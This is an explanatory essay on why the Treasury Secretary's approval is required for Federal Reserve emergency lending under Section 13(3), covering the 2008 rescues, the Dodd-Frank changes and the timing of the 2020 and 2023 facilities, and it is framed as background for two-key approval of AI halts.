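# Treasury approval of Federal Reserve emergency lending: a two-key check and its lessons for AI halts

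## Who must agree before the Federal Reserve can lend in an emergency?

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States. In Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, Congress gave it the power to lend, during a financial crisis, to firms and markets it does not normally serve. Before 2010, the Fed's governors could use this power by their own vote. Since then, they have also needed prior approval from the Treasury Secretary, who heads the federal government's finance department and sits in the President's cabinet. The Fed's experience with this rule in the 2020 pandemic and the 2023 bank failures is relevant to whether an AI halt, meaning an order to stop or restrict the training, deployment or running of an AI system, should also need a second authority's approval.

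### The Fed, the Treasury and the lender of last resort

The Fed, which Congress created in 1913, consists of twelve regional Reserve Banks under a Board of Governors in Washington. In general the Board makes policy and the Reserve Banks carry it out, including by making the loans. The President nominates the Board's seven governors and the Senate confirms them for single terms of 14 years, though few stay that long. *Federal Reserve* (2026), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, says a President may remove a governor only "for cause", while cabinet members serve at will. The Fed also funds itself, mostly with income from securities it owns, and does not depend on Congress for an annual budget. The Treasury Secretary has none of these protections, so requiring the Secretary's signature brings someone who answers directly to the President into a decision that otherwise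 belongs to people the President cannot easily replace.

The Fed's oldest job is to act as lender of last resort. A sound bank can still run out of cash, because its depositors can withdraw their money in a day while its loans take years to be repaid. If it has to sell its assets in a hurry, the losses can ruin it. A central bank can prevent this by lending it cash, with the assets as collateral, until the panic passes. The same thing can happen to other firms that borrow short-term and lend long-term, and Section 13(3) is the Fed's main tool for lending to them.

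### What the Fed can do without the Treasury

Most of the Fed's lending and buying needs no consent from the Treasury. Banks can borrow for up to 90 days at the discount window, the Fed's standing facility for them. Under the Legal Information Institute's *12 CFR § 201.4*, the Reserve Bank judges whether a bank is in good enough condition for the standard loan. On 15 March 2023, after a run on several large banks, discount window loans reached $295.7 billion, the highest figure ever in nominal dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service.

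Open market operations are the Fed's purchases and sales of securities, mostly government debt. The Federal Open Market Committee, made up of the seven governors and five Reserve Bank presidents, decides on them. After the pandemic began, purchases almost doubled the Fed's balance sheet, to $8.9 trillion. The Fed also runs swap lines, which supply dollars to foreign central banks in exchange for their currencies. Those central banks can then lend the dollars to banks in their countries. The Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Disclosure Requirements and Other Provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act* lists swap lines separately from Section 13(3) facilities.

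Section 13(13) of the Federal Reserve Act gives Reserve Banks a lesser-known power similar to emergency lending. A Reserve Bank can lend to borrowers other than banks for up to 90 days if the only collateral is debt that the US government or one of its agencies has issued or fully guaranteed. Circumstances must be unusual and exigent, the borrower must have no other source of credit, and the rate must be higher than any the Fed charges banks. The Reserve Bank must consult the Board first, but the rule does not require it to ask the Treasury Secretary.

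Whether the Treasury must approve a Fed lending program depends more on the legal authority the Fed uses than on the type of borrower. The Bank Term Funding Program of March 2023 lent to banks, which could already borrow from the discount window. But it lent for up to a year, and against the full face value of bonds whose market price had fallen. The Fed set it up under Section 13(3), so it needed the Treasury Secretary's approval.

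### The conditions of Section 13(3)

Congress added the section in 1932. The Fed made 123 small loans under it by 1936, then lent nothing to nonbanks under it until 2008, when it used the section to support whole markets and rescue individual firms. Those rescues led Congress to rewrite the section in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which overhauled financial regulation after the crisis. The current text is in the Federal Reserve Board's *Section 13. Powers of Federal Reserve Banks*. Congress also told the Board to write a rule with the details, in consultation with the Treasury Secretary. The Board issued it in December 2015 as *Extensions of Credit by Federal Reserve Banks*, after receiving fewer than a dozen comments, most of them in favor of tighter limits.

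At least five governors must vote for a facility, the usual word for a lending or asset-buying program under the section, even if some seats are empty. Three opponents can stop a facility when seven governors are in office, but one is enough when there are only five, as in the spring of 2020. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to Congress Pursuant to Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* for the Commercial Paper Funding Facility, which supported the market for companies' short-term debt, records that all five members voted for it on 17 March.

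Congress made exceptions for when the Board has too few members or cannot reach some of them. Under the U.S. Code, if fewer than five governors hold office, they can act by unanimous vote. If some governors in office cannot be reached, as few as two can act. All the available governors must take part and agree that there is an emergency and the borrower cannot get credit elsewhere, that action is necessary to prevent or limit serious harm to the economy or the financial system, that every means of contacting the others has failed, and that the matter cannot wait. The Fed must be able to demand repayment of such a loan at any time. The Board noted in its *Rules of Organization* (2017) that since 1936 it had had fewer than five members only on a few occasions, and briefly. Both exceptions relax only the number of governors required, and neither covers a Treasury Secretary whom the Board cannot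 reach.

Emergency lending requires "unusual and exigent" circumstances, a phrase Congress did not define. In its March 2020 *Federal Reserve* report on emergency lending, the Congressional Research Service interprets the phrase as implying that financial conditions are not normal, and notes that some people who commented on the draft rule wanted a sharper definition. The Board did not provide one, but committed to publishing a description of the circumstances within seven days of authorizing a facility. The Board's governors decide whether circumstances meet the standard. In 2023, they based their finding on the bank failures and the stress those failures had caused at other banks (Arseneau, Klee and colleagues, 2025, *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 2023 Banking Turmoil*).

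A facility must have "broad-based eligibility". The statute rules out a program that takes assets off the books of "a single and specific company" or helps one such company avoid bankruptcy. Several commenters warned that the Fed could put two failing firms into one program and call it broad. The Board responded with three requirements. A facility must aim to provide liquidity, meaning ready cash, to an identifiable market or sector. It may not aim to save any number of specific firms from bankruptcy. And at least five persons or firms must be eligible to borrow. A facility built to save six failing firms would meet the five-borrower test but still break the rule. The Board said it could no longer do what it did in 2008 for the investment bank Bear Stearns or the insurer AIG, even by setting up one facility for both.

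Each loan must be backed by collateral that satisfies the Reserve Bank. The Bank must assign the collateral a "lendable value", usually its market value less a discount, before or when it first lends. The statute requires enough security to protect taxpayers from loss, which gives the Fed wide discretion. The 2023 bank program applied no discount and valued bonds above their market price. Its protection came from a claim on the borrowing bank's other assets and from $25 billion of Treasury money.

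Insolvent firms may not borrow. Congress counted a firm as insolvent only if it was already in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding, which would exclude few firms in a panic. The Board also counts any firm that has generally failed to pay its undisputed debts as they came due during the 90 days before it borrows. The Board or a Reserve Bank can find a firm insolvent on other evidence too, such as recent audited accounts. A firm may not borrow to pass the money to an insolvent one. To judge solvency, the Reserve Bank can rely on a written certificate from the borrower's chief executive or another authorized officer. If the certificate contains a knowing and material falsehood, the whole loan falls due at once and the Fed refers the case to law enforcement.

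Borrowers must also be unable to get adequate credit from other banks, though evidence about the market as a whole is enough to show this. The Fed must charge a penalty rate, which the Board defined as one above the market rate in normal times. Such a rate can still attract borrowers in a panic, when private lenders charge far more or won't lend at all, but it drives them away once markets recover.

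Finally, the Treasury Secretary must agree. A single sentence of the statute bars the Board from establishing any program or facility without the Secretary's "prior approval". Congress set no test for the Secretary to apply and no deadline for an answer, and it did not require the Secretary to give reasons. The governors, by contrast, must publish a justification and send it to two congressional committees. The Board's rule only repeats the approval requirement. One commenter wanted the Board to seek a joint resolution of Congress as well, as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, must do for some emergency actions. The Board declined because Congress had considered what procedures to impose and had chosen the Secretary's approval.

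Section 13(3) requires the Treasury Secretary's approval but does not require the Treasury to commit money. The Treasury has still put its own funds behind many facilities to absorb losses. In March 2020 the Secretary approved six facilities, and the Treasury pledged money to five of them.

### Two keys, and the order in which they turn

This is a two-key rule, in which an action needs the consent of two separate authorities and either can block it. The term comes from nuclear weapons control, where two officers must each turn a key before a missile can launch. Here the Board and the Secretary hold the keys. Unlike missile officers, who act on someone else's order, they each decide for themselves whether the Federal Reserve should lend.

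A facility goes from idea to first loan roughly as follows.

1. Staff at the Board and the Reserve Banks draft the terms: which market, which borrowers, what collateral, what rate. Neither keyholder has acted formally yet, but either can end the matter by making it clear that a yes will not come.
2. The Board votes on whether circumstances are unusual and exigent and on which Reserve Banks may lend. On 18 March 2020, according to the Federal Reserve Board's report to Congress, it authorized the Boston Reserve Bank to run a facility for money market funds. On 8 April, as the Federal Reserve Board reported, it authorized all twelve Reserve Banks to finance lenders to small businesses. Without enough votes the proposal dies.
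3. The Secretary approves or does not. Approval must come before the Board establishes the facility, but the law does not fix whether it comes before or after the governors vote. A refusal kills the proposal, and since there is no deadline, so can silence.
4. The Board announces the facility and reports to Congress within seven days. The Federal Reserve Board (2020) announced its commercial paper facility at 10:45 on the morning of 17 March, and said only that it "will establish" one. Reports usually reach Congress before a facility opens. The committees can object, but the section gives them no power to stop it.
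5. The Reserve Bank builds the facility. It writes the loan agreements and decides how to value collateral. Sometimes it sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that borrows from the Fed and buys the loans or bonds. This step can take much longer than the approvals, or almost no time: the 2023 bank program ran on the discount window's existing systems and opened on Monday 13 March, the morning after its announcement. The Board can still cancel at this point. Neither the section nor the rule contains a procedure by which the Secretary could withdraw consent.
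6. A borrower applies, certifies that it is solvent and pledges collateral. The Reserve Bank can turn it down, because the rule gives nobody a right to a loan. The Secretary's approval attaches to the facility as a whole, so individual loans do not need it.

Under the 2015 rule, a facility must stop making new loans within a year of its first loan. The Board can renew the facility for up to a year at a time if five governors find that the emergency continues and that the facility still provides liquidity in an appropriate way, and if the Secretary approves again. The Board's own rule requires this second approval. The statute requires only that the Board's procedures end each program "in a timely and orderly fashion", so the Board could in principle rewrite the renewal clause after consulting the Secretary, without the Secretary's agreement. Loans already made continue until they are due.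 The 2023 bank program stopped lending on 11 March 2024, and the last borrowers repaid by 7 March 2025.

The Board can close a facility at any time without the Treasury Secretary's approval. It must review each facility at least every six months and close it once conditions no longer justify it. The Secretary has no formal power to order a closure but can refuse to approve a renewal, in which case the facility expires at the end of its year. The rule also does not require the Secretary's consent to new terms on an open facility. In January 2024 the Board raised the minimum rate on new loans from the bank program, after some banks had begun to borrow because the Fed paid more on deposits than it charged for the loans.

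The Treasury Secretary can block a facility but cannot create one. Only the Board can authorize a Reserve Bank to lend, and section 13(3) does not let the Secretary force a vote or direct a Reserve Bank. If the Board refuses to lend, the Secretary has to find the money elsewhere, either in a fund the Treasury controls or through an appropriation from Congress. If the Secretary refuses a facility, the Board can still use the discount window, buy government debt or lend against it, but those tools do little for a firm outside banking whose only collateral is corporate bonds or car loans.

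## Why did Congress add the Treasury's signature, and which loans should need it?

Congress gave the Fed its emergency lending power on 21 July 1932 and included no role for the Treasury. The Dodd-Frank Act, which took effect on 21 July 2010, added a requirement for the Treasury Secretary's approval. For nearly all of the 78 years between, it mattered little who had to approve emergency loans, because the Fed made so few of them.

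### The years without a second key

Congress meant the emergency lending power to help businesses that banks had turned away, and President Hoover wanted the Fed to use it at once. Harvard law professor Hal Scott recounts in *An Essay on The Fed and the U.S. Treasury* (2021) that Hoover thought the banks' refusals to lend were enough to make circumstances unusual and exigent. An earlier proposal would have given the power to the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lending agency, and required loans to be "fully and adequately" secured. Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt, who in 2008 were the top lawyers at the Board, the New York Fed and the Treasury, note in *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* (2018) that Congress chose the Fed and left that phrase out. The Fed made 123 of these loans in the 1930s, totaling about $1.5 million, to borrowers including a vegetable farmer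 and a typewriter manufacturer.

The Board invoked the section a few more times before 2008 without making a loan. In 1966 it authorized Reserve Banks to lend to banks outside the Federal Reserve System because some of them "might" face unusual withdrawals, and it did much the same in 1969. In 1980 it invoked the section for a Michigan bank. Scott concludes that the Board never treated "unusual and exigent" as much of a limit. In 1991 Congress widened the power so that the Fed could lend to securities firms in a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash, again without requiring the Treasury's approval.

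### Paulson's letters

The first loan of the financial crisis went to Bear Stearns on Friday 14 March 2008. One of the Board's five members was traveling and could not be reached, so the other four approved the loan under the exception for absent governors. Over the weekend JPMorgan Chase offered to buy the firm if the Fed took on about $30 billion of Bear's assets. Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed at the time, writes in *The Early Phases of the Financial Crisis* (2019) that the New York Fed first asked the Treasury for a guarantee against loss. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson consulted his general counsel and concluded that he had no authority to give one.

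Meanwhile the New York Fed looked more closely at the assets and judged that it would probably make a small profit if it held them until the recession was over. It could therefore call the loan "secured to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank, as the law required. Geithner still wanted the Secretary on record and asked him for a letter.

In his letter of 17 March, Paulson (2008) called the Bear Stearns loan "appropriate and in the government's interest". He acknowledged that the New York Fed would treat any loss as an expense that might reduce what it pays to the Treasury. This acknowledgment changed nothing, because the Fed hands its profits to the Treasury and a loss would have reduced the government's revenue whether or not he signed. He did not promise to make up a loss, and the law did not require his consent. The letter's value to the Fed was political, because if the loan went bad,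 the Secretary could not claim that the Fed had acted without his support.

Paulson used the same wording about losses in two bigger rescues, those of AIG and Citigroup. The Fed announced its loan to AIG on 16 September, and Paulson wrote on 8 October that he "fully" supported it. He also wrote that the New York Fed's part in guaranteeing some of Citigroup's assets had been necessary to prevent substantial disruption. The Congressional Research Service (2008) put the Fed's loan for Bear Stearns at $28.82 billion and its commitment to AIG at up to $112.5 billion. The Citigroup guarantee, which the Fed shared with other parts of the government, covered losses on $306 billion of assets.

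Geithner writes that the Bear Stearns letter created an expectation that the Fed would ask for another one next time. Alvarez and colleagues argue that when Congress later required Treasury approval, it in effect wrote the Fed's crisis practice into law. That is only partly right, because these letters concerned rescues of individual firms. The AIG letter also came three weeks after the loan, so the Secretary was not exercising any power to stop it.

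### Did the Secretary already have a veto?

Paulson may have had that power in practice, though he had no statutory authority to prevent a loan. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 after the Fed declined to rescue it. The economist Laurence Ball, whose work Scott cites, found that Paulson had pressed Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, not to lend to Lehman. In Ball's account, Paulson did not want to be known as "Mr. Bailout".

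Geithner, like Alvarez and colleagues, gives a different explanation. The British bank Barclays was interested in buying Lehman, but it could not guarantee Lehman's trading debts until its own shareholders had voted, which would have taken weeks. The Fed's lawyers decided that the Fed could not legally give an unlimited guarantee in the meantime. The other option was to lend Lehman enough to keep going on its own, but officials doubted that Lehman had the collateral. Geithner thought such a loan would only have paid for other creditors to get out.

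Geithner and the lawyers took part in the events they describe, so they have a stake in this explanation. Still, both accounts could be true, since Paulson may have opposed a rescue that the law did not allow anyway. His pressure would have been decisive only if Lehman had enough collateral, and estimates of the firm's net worth vary widely. The lowest estimate Geithner lists is minus $200 billion, while Ball estimates it at between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion.

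If Ball is right, a Treasury Secretary could block a loan in 2008 without taking responsibility for the decision. Scott at first took this as a reason to keep the Treasury out of the Fed's lending, but it can equally be a reason to make the Secretary sign, so that the public knows who decided. The present rule achieves that only for approvals, because the Fed must report the facilities it authorizes but nobody has to report one that the Secretary turned down.

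### From the Treasury's draft to the Dodd-Frank Act

Politicians were slow to react to the Bear Stearns loan. It was non-recourse, so if the assets backing it fell short, the Fed could not claim the difference from JPMorgan. Phillip Swagel, who was an assistant secretary at the Treasury, recalls in *The Financial Crisis* (2009) that "the political class" took some time to realize that the Fed in effect bore the losses on $29 billion of "possibly dodgy assets".

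Swagel also explains why the Treasury did not take these risks itself. In March and April 2008 its staff listed options such as buying bad assets and putting capital into banks. They thought this was the Treasury's job, because financial firms were short of capital more than of cash. But every option needed a vote in Congress, and they saw no chance of winning one until the crisis was "at the doorstep". Until October 2008, according to Alvarez and colleagues, the Fed's emergency lending was the government's only tool for a failing financial firm that was not a bank.

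In July 2009 the Treasury, now led by Geithner, circulated draft legislation titled *Additional Improvements for Financial Crisis Management*. It made a single change to Section 13(3), inserting "and upon the prior written approval of the Secretary of the Treasury" after the words "five members". The Treasury was proposing to require a letter like the one Geithner had asked for in March 2008, when the law did not require it.

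The Treasury's draft left the rest of the section alone, including the power to lend to a single failing firm. Congress kept the approval requirement, without the word "written", but removed that power. The Secretary and the Board therefore cannot agree to save the next AIG, as they could have under the draft. The Secretary's consent applies instead to programs for whole markets, like the commercial paper facility that the Fed opened in 2008 without Treasury money.

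Some proposals in Congress went well beyond emergency lending. In 2009 Senator Christopher Dodd introduced a bill that would have ended the Fed's supervision of state-chartered member banks and left it supervising only the largest financial companies. The Treasury's signature was a small concession by comparison, which may be one reason Fed officials did not fight it in public. Scott writes that every Treasury and Fed official he spoke to privately after 2010 thought the new limits on lending to nonbanks undesirable, though he names none of them. In public the Fed called the limits acceptable and concentrated on resisting further ones. Scott adds that anyone who questioned the limits would have been accused of wanting to bail out Wall Street again.

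The people who ran the 2008 rescues seem to have minded the signature requirement less than the ban on saving single firms. Geithner lists the emergency powers that Congress removed or weakened, as do Alvarez and colleagues, and neither list includes the Fed's freedom to lend without the Treasury Secretary's approval.

Members of Congress continued to press for tighter limits. In August 2014 Senator David Vitter and several colleagues wrote to the Board about its draft rule. Yellen (2015), by then the Fed's chair, replied with a list of the changes the Board had made in response. A 2015 House bill, which did not become law, would have added a third key by requiring nine of the twelve Reserve Bank presidents to agree as well. Reserve Bank presidents are Fed insiders who do not answer to voters or the White House, so requiring their consent would have made lending harder without making it more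 democratic. Their consent might also have been difficult to get quickly, since the Board could not reach its fifth governor on the morning of the Bear Stearns loan.

### Lending as a way of spending

In his book *Connectedness and Contagion*, Scott opposed the Treasury's role, but he now thinks that risky emergency lending should be solely the Treasury's responsibility.

Scott argues that taxpayers carry the risk of every emergency loan, as Paulson had acknowledged in his letters. The Fed can create money, so a loss would not bankrupt it, but a loss would reduce the profits it pays to the Treasury. In the peak year of 2015 these payments came to $117 billion, or 3.6 percent of the government's general revenue. The Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation, meaning a law in which Congress provides the money. Scott concludes that lending to a borrower who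 may well not repay is a spending decision, and that elected government should make it.

In 2017 he and four economists, Charles Calomiris, Glenn Hubbard, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Allan Meltzer, proposed a rule along these lines. They wanted specific, observable tests for when a Fed loan becomes a matter of public spending. A loan to a firm that was insolvent, or substantially likely to become so, would need the Treasury's approval and a promise to cover any loss. A loan with good collateral or to a highly rated borrower would need neither. The Treasury would sign less often than under present law, which requires its approval for even the safest facility, but each signature would matter more because it would commit the Treasury to cover losses.

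The constitutional basis for this is uncertain. Scott admits no case law directly addresses the question. The closest he can find is *Synar v. United States*, which if anything counts against him, because a panel of judges said in passing that Congress could let the Comptroller General, an unelected official, impose cuts across the federal budget.

George Selgin of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a stricter argument in 2020, drawing on a 1988 article by the legal scholar Kate Stith. Stith holds that all money received by any part of the government is public money, which no official may spend without permission from Congress. This principle does not obviously cover the Fed, because the regional Reserve Banks are legally private corporations, but Selgin argues that it does because Congress has since claimed their profits. A 2015 law capped the surplus they could keep at $10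 billion, and a 2018 law lowered the cap to $6.825 billion. They must hand over anything above it. He concludes that the Fed may lose only as much money as Congress has provided to cover its losses.

Selgin also cites a precedent. From 1934 to 1958 the Fed had a separate power to lend to smaller businesses. Many of the loans had hardly any security, and the Treasury supplied $140 million to cover losses. By 1940 the loans had returned minus 3 percent, and in the 1950s the Fed's chairman, William McChesney Martin, encouraged Congress to take the power away. The legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown disagrees with Selgin's reading of the law. He argues that nothing in the Federal Reserve Act requires the Treasury to take part in the Fed's lending, and that Congress did not forbid the Fed to take losses. Selgin replies that the Dodd-Frank Act requires security "sufficient to protect taxpayers from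 losses".

Even if Selgin is right, his argument supports requiring an appropriation from Congress more than requiring the Secretary's signature. The Secretary belongs to the executive branch and cannot exercise Congress's control over spending. If a Secretary approved a risky facility that Congress had not funded, that would satisfy the approval requirement in Section 13(3), but on Selgin's view the Fed would still have no right to lose any money on it. The signature fits Scott's looser version better, because that version counts the administration as well as Congress as part of the elected government.

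### What the signature costs

Scott had earlier objected that the signature infringes on the Fed's independence as lender of last resort. He also argued that it adds little, because the law already requires solvent borrowers and collateral, which leave little risk for the Treasury to approve. He gave up the second objection because a firm can pass the Board's solvency test and still be close to failure, and because collateral is hard to value, especially for risky borrowers.

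The point about independence is harder to settle. Scott himself describes a broad consensus that the Fed should be independent in setting monetary policy, mainly interest rates. The disagreement is over whether the same reasons apply to choosing who gets a loan. Geithner thinks they do, at least in part. Nobody can predict how a panic will develop, so he wants officials to have wide discretion in a crisis and "some independence from the inevitable pressures of politics". Scott answers that a decision to lend to people who may not repay is already political.

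Swagel's memoir offers some support for Geithner's worry. In 2007 the White House did not want to spend public money on preventing home foreclosures, because some of it would have gone to people who had borrowed irresponsibly. Members of Congress demanded action but would not vote to pay for it. Swagel also complains of "chronic disorganization" inside the Treasury. Giving the Secretary a veto exposes the Fed's lending to these pressures and failings, and emergency loans are likely to be unpopular just when they are needed.

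The signature may also hurt the Fed when the Secretary approves a program. Facilities carry the Fed's name, but Scott strongly believes that the Treasury dictated the important terms of the 2020 facilities. He infers this mainly from the Treasury's power to refuse. If such a program failed, the public would probably blame the Fed, which could also weaken its independence in setting interest rates. Scott would therefore give risky programs to the Treasury in name as well as in fact, with the Fed as adviser and agent. That would require new legislation, and until then he wants the government to disclose much more about the Treasury's part in designing facilities.

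### Is there a line between safe and risky loans?

Scott's proposal depends on sorting loans into two kinds. If a sound firm cannot borrow because lenders have pulled back from everyone, it has a liquidity problem, and he would let the Fed decide alone. If the firm's own weakness is part of the reason, it has a credit problem, and he would leave the decision to elected government. This distinction works poorly for the loans of 2008, which are a good test of it.

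The Bear Stearns loan is hard to classify as safe or risky. The New York Fed expected to come out slightly ahead, so by its own estimate the loan was reasonably safe. But it had first asked for a government guarantee, which suggests it saw a real risk. It eventually got all its money back with interest.

AIG is a harder case, because informed people still disagree about how to classify it. Scott describes it as insolvent. Geithner thought its insurance businesses were stable and valuable enough to support a loan, which he says is why the Fed could help AIG but not Lehman. The first $85 billion did not stabilize the company, and the government's commitment grew to $185 billion, including capital from the Treasury. Taxpayers eventually made a $23 billion profit. Either side can cite this history, since the loan was repaid, but only after the Treasury added money the Fed could not provide.

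Judging a loan's risk is difficult partly because the value of the collateral depends on how long the lender can wait. Geithner explains that the Fed could value Bear Stearns's assets more highly than the market did, because it had a low cost of funds and could hold them through the recession. The same loan could therefore be risky for a bank that might have to sell in a month and fairly safe for the Fed. An official who wants to lend can classify the loan as safe by assuming a longer wait.

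The tests that Calomiris and his co-authors proposed would leave less room for this, but they depend on measures that can fail in a crisis. A rule that exempted highly rated borrowers, for example, would rely on credit ratings, and AIG was among the highest-rated large financial companies in the world before the crisis.

Whether the Fed could lose money is not a workable test either, because the Fed takes that risk whenever it buys long-term government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Scott would not require the Treasury's consent for these purchases, arguing that the risk is inseparable from monetary policy and that the Fed takes a loss only if it sells. This distinction is reasonable, but it weakens the original argument, because a dollar lost on bonds reduces the government's revenue as much as a dollar lost on a loan.

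### Who decides which loans are risky?

Since the line is unclear, it matters who draws it. Scott would let the Treasury decide for nonbanks, with advice from the Fed, and the Fed decide for banks. He worries less about collateral when the borrower is a bank. Under his plan, the Fed would still have to wait for the Treasury to find a nonbank loan safe before making it. This would be faster than the present rule only if the Treasury cleared whole types of loans in advance. If the Fed drew the line for nonbanks, it could avoid the check by being too optimistic about the borrower. On Scott's own view of AIG, that is roughly what happened in 2008.

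In Britain, the central bank mostly decides which loans need the Treasury's approval. The Bank of England and the British Treasury were confused about their roles in the 2008 crisis, particularly in rescuing the bank Northern Rock, and later set out those roles in a memorandum. Scott explains that the Bank of England lends on its own to banks, broker-dealers and certain other firms in the normal course of business. It needs the Treasury's approval for emergency loans to firms that are solvent but "at risk", whether or not they are banks. The Bank largely decides which firms those are, though it may ask the Treasury informally even when it does not think it has to. The Treasury's approval appears to come with a promise to cover losses, but Scott has found no published guidance that confirms this.

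American law can let a weak bank borrow from the Fed without the Treasury's consent but require consent for a strong nonbank. The British rule fits better with the argument that consent should depend on the risk to public money. But the Bank of England, like the Fed, could judge a borrower too kindly.

The British Treasury also has a power that its American counterpart lacks. In exceptional circumstances, and with oversight from Parliament, it can direct the Bank of England to lend to firms that the Bank does not consider solvent, on terms that the Treasury sets. The Bank then acts as the Treasury's agent, keeps the loans in a separate legal entity and passes any losses to the Treasury. The government used this power in the pandemic to buy companies' short-term debt. Loans made under such a direction don't need the Bank's approval, but the Treasury is clearly responsible for them.

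Selgin describes two plans from other economists that would let the Fed lend first and pass the risk to the government afterwards. Marvin Goodfriend suggested to Congress in 2013 that the Fed's emergency loans should be only "bridge" loans, with Congress arranging and guaranteeing their replacement. James Nason and Charles Plosser proposed a standing agreement under which the Treasury would take over risky assets from the Fed after a set period and give it government securities in return. Both plans would allow a quick first decision, but Congress would have to authorize and pay for the commitment in advance. In the spring of 2008, just after the rescue of Bear Stearns, Swagel and his colleagues found it "unimaginable" that Congress would give the Treasury a rescue fund.

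## Did the need for Treasury approval slow emergency lending in 2020 and 2023?

The Fed first needed the Treasury Secretary's approval for emergency lending in March 2020, when the pandemic set off a panic in financial markets. Steven Mnuchin, then the Secretary, approved all 13 facilities the Fed set up that year. Judging by the published dates, the Fed waited at most about two days for his first approval. Agreeing on terms probably took longer for at least one program. Most of the delay came afterwards, while the Fed was building the programs, and the slowest took 14 weeks to open.

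### From Sunday to Tuesday in March 2020

On Sunday 15 March the Fed used the tools that need no outside approval. It cut interest rates to near zero, began buying government-backed debt on a huge scale and eased the terms of its swap lines. Markets plunged on Monday morning anyway, and investors clamored for emergency lending. The New York Times' *How Powell and Mnuchin Became the Duo in Charge* (2020) reports that Mnuchin had been in near-constant contact with Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, and agreed that the Fed should use its emergency powers. By the time the forms reached the Treasury, his signature was "a formality".

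The governors voted for the commercial paper facility, Mnuchin approved it and the Fed announced it, all on Tuesday 17 March. The Fed's press release that morning mentioned his approval. In the U.S. Treasury's *Statement from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin* (2020), he said he had "just sent" Powell the approval letter.

Once the Fed's own tools had failed, the approval requirement can have delayed lending by no more than the time from Sunday evening to Tuesday morning, which is less than two days. The delay was probably shorter, since staff also had to draft terms and the governors had to vote. The requirement may have caused some delay before that Sunday too. The Times notes that the 2010 law had made emergency lending harder to start, and the Fed may have left it until last for that reason. It may also have hoped that lower rates and bond purchases would be enough.

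Mnuchin's later approvals also came quickly. According to the Federal Reserve Board, by 25 March the governors had expanded both the commercial paper facility and the money market fund facility with his consent.

The Fed moved more slowly in 2008, when it did not need Treasury approval, than in 2020, when it did. WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Announces Commercial Paper Funding Facility* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the 2008 version of the facility came several weeks after markets turned volatile, while the 2020 version came near the start. The Fed announced six market-wide facilities between 11 March and 25 November 2008, and six between 17 and 23 March 2020. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the approval requirement, because the 2008 crisis came in waves and staff had to invent the programs. But any delay from Treasury approval in 2020 was small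 enough for ready-made designs to outweigh it.

### The dates

GAO's *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, gives the announcement and opening dates for all the 2020 facilities. Most of the approval dates come from the Board's reports to Congress. "By" in the approval column means approval came no later than the announcement.

First-loan dates are harder to find. For most of the later facilities, the best guide is the day the Fed first published a list of transactions, as recorded in its index of reports (Federal Reserve 2020). "By" in the last column refers to that day, so the first loan may have come weeks earlier. The index has no such list for the dealer facility. "Vehicle" means that the facility worked through a special purpose vehicle.

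| Facility | Design | Approved | Announced | Opened | Days from announcement to opening | First loan or purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Term Funding Program | New, direct loans | 12 March 2023 | 12 March 2023 | 13 March 2023 | 1 | Within days |
| Primary Dealer Credit Facility (securities dealers) | 2008 copy, direct loans | 17 March 2020 | 17 March | 20 March | 3 | – |
| Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility | 2008 copy, direct loans | 18 March | 18 March | 23 March | 5 | 23 March |
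| Paycheck Protection Program Liquidity Facility (lenders to small businesses) | New, direct loans | 8 April | 9 April | 16 April | 7 | By 15 May |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | 2008 copy, vehicle | 17 March | 17 March | 14 April | 28 | 14 April |
| Municipal Liquidity Facility (states and cities) | New, vehicle | By 9 April | 9 April | 26 May | 47 | By 15 June |
| Main Street, nonprofit loans (two facilities) | New, vehicle | By 17 July | 17 July | 4 September | 49 | None listed by 11 December |
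| Secondary Market Corporate Credit Facility (existing bonds and bond funds) | New, vehicle | 22 March | 23 March | 12 May | 50 | By 29 May |
| Main Street, priority loans | New, vehicle | By 30 April | 30 April | 6 July | 67 | By 6 August |
| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility (investors in bundled consumer and business loans) | 2008 copy, vehicle | By 23 March | 23 March | 17 June | 86 | By 10 July |
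| Main Street, new and expanded loans (two facilities) | New, vehicle | By 9 April | 9 April | 6 July | 88 | By 6 August |
| Primary Market Corporate Credit Facility (new bonds) | New, vehicle | 22 March | 23 March | 29 June | 98 | None listed by 11 December |

Delays in most of these programs worried Congress. It had provided money for the Fed's facilities in the CARES Act, the relief law that President Trump signed on 27 March, and had set up the Congressional Oversight Commission to monitor how the Treasury and the Fed used the money. On 18 June the Commission (2020) reported that most of the facilities using this money were still not operating.

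### Why some programs took months

Fed officials told GAO that they could reopen the 2008 programs quickly because staff already knew them. Most of the new programs lent to nonfinancial companies, and working out how to do so took time. The dates partly support this. The four reopened programs opened 3, 5, 28 and 86 days after they were announced. If Main Street counts as one program, dated by its earliest facilities, the five new programs of 2020 opened after 7, 47, 50, 88 and 98 days. The median new program took about a month longer to open than the median reopened one.

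There are big exceptions, however. The facility for small-business lenders was new and opened in a week, while the one for asset-backed securities was a copy and took twelve weeks. The delay seems to depend more on whether the Fed could lend directly or had to work through a special purpose vehicle. Every 2020 facility that lent directly opened within a week, and every one that used a vehicle took at least four weeks. A vehicle needs its own contracts and often outside managers. For the corporate bond purchases, the Fed had a subsidiary of BlackRock, the asset manager, set up the buying. The Secretary had approved both the quick and the slow facilities by the time they were announced, so the wait for his formal consent cannot explain the gap.

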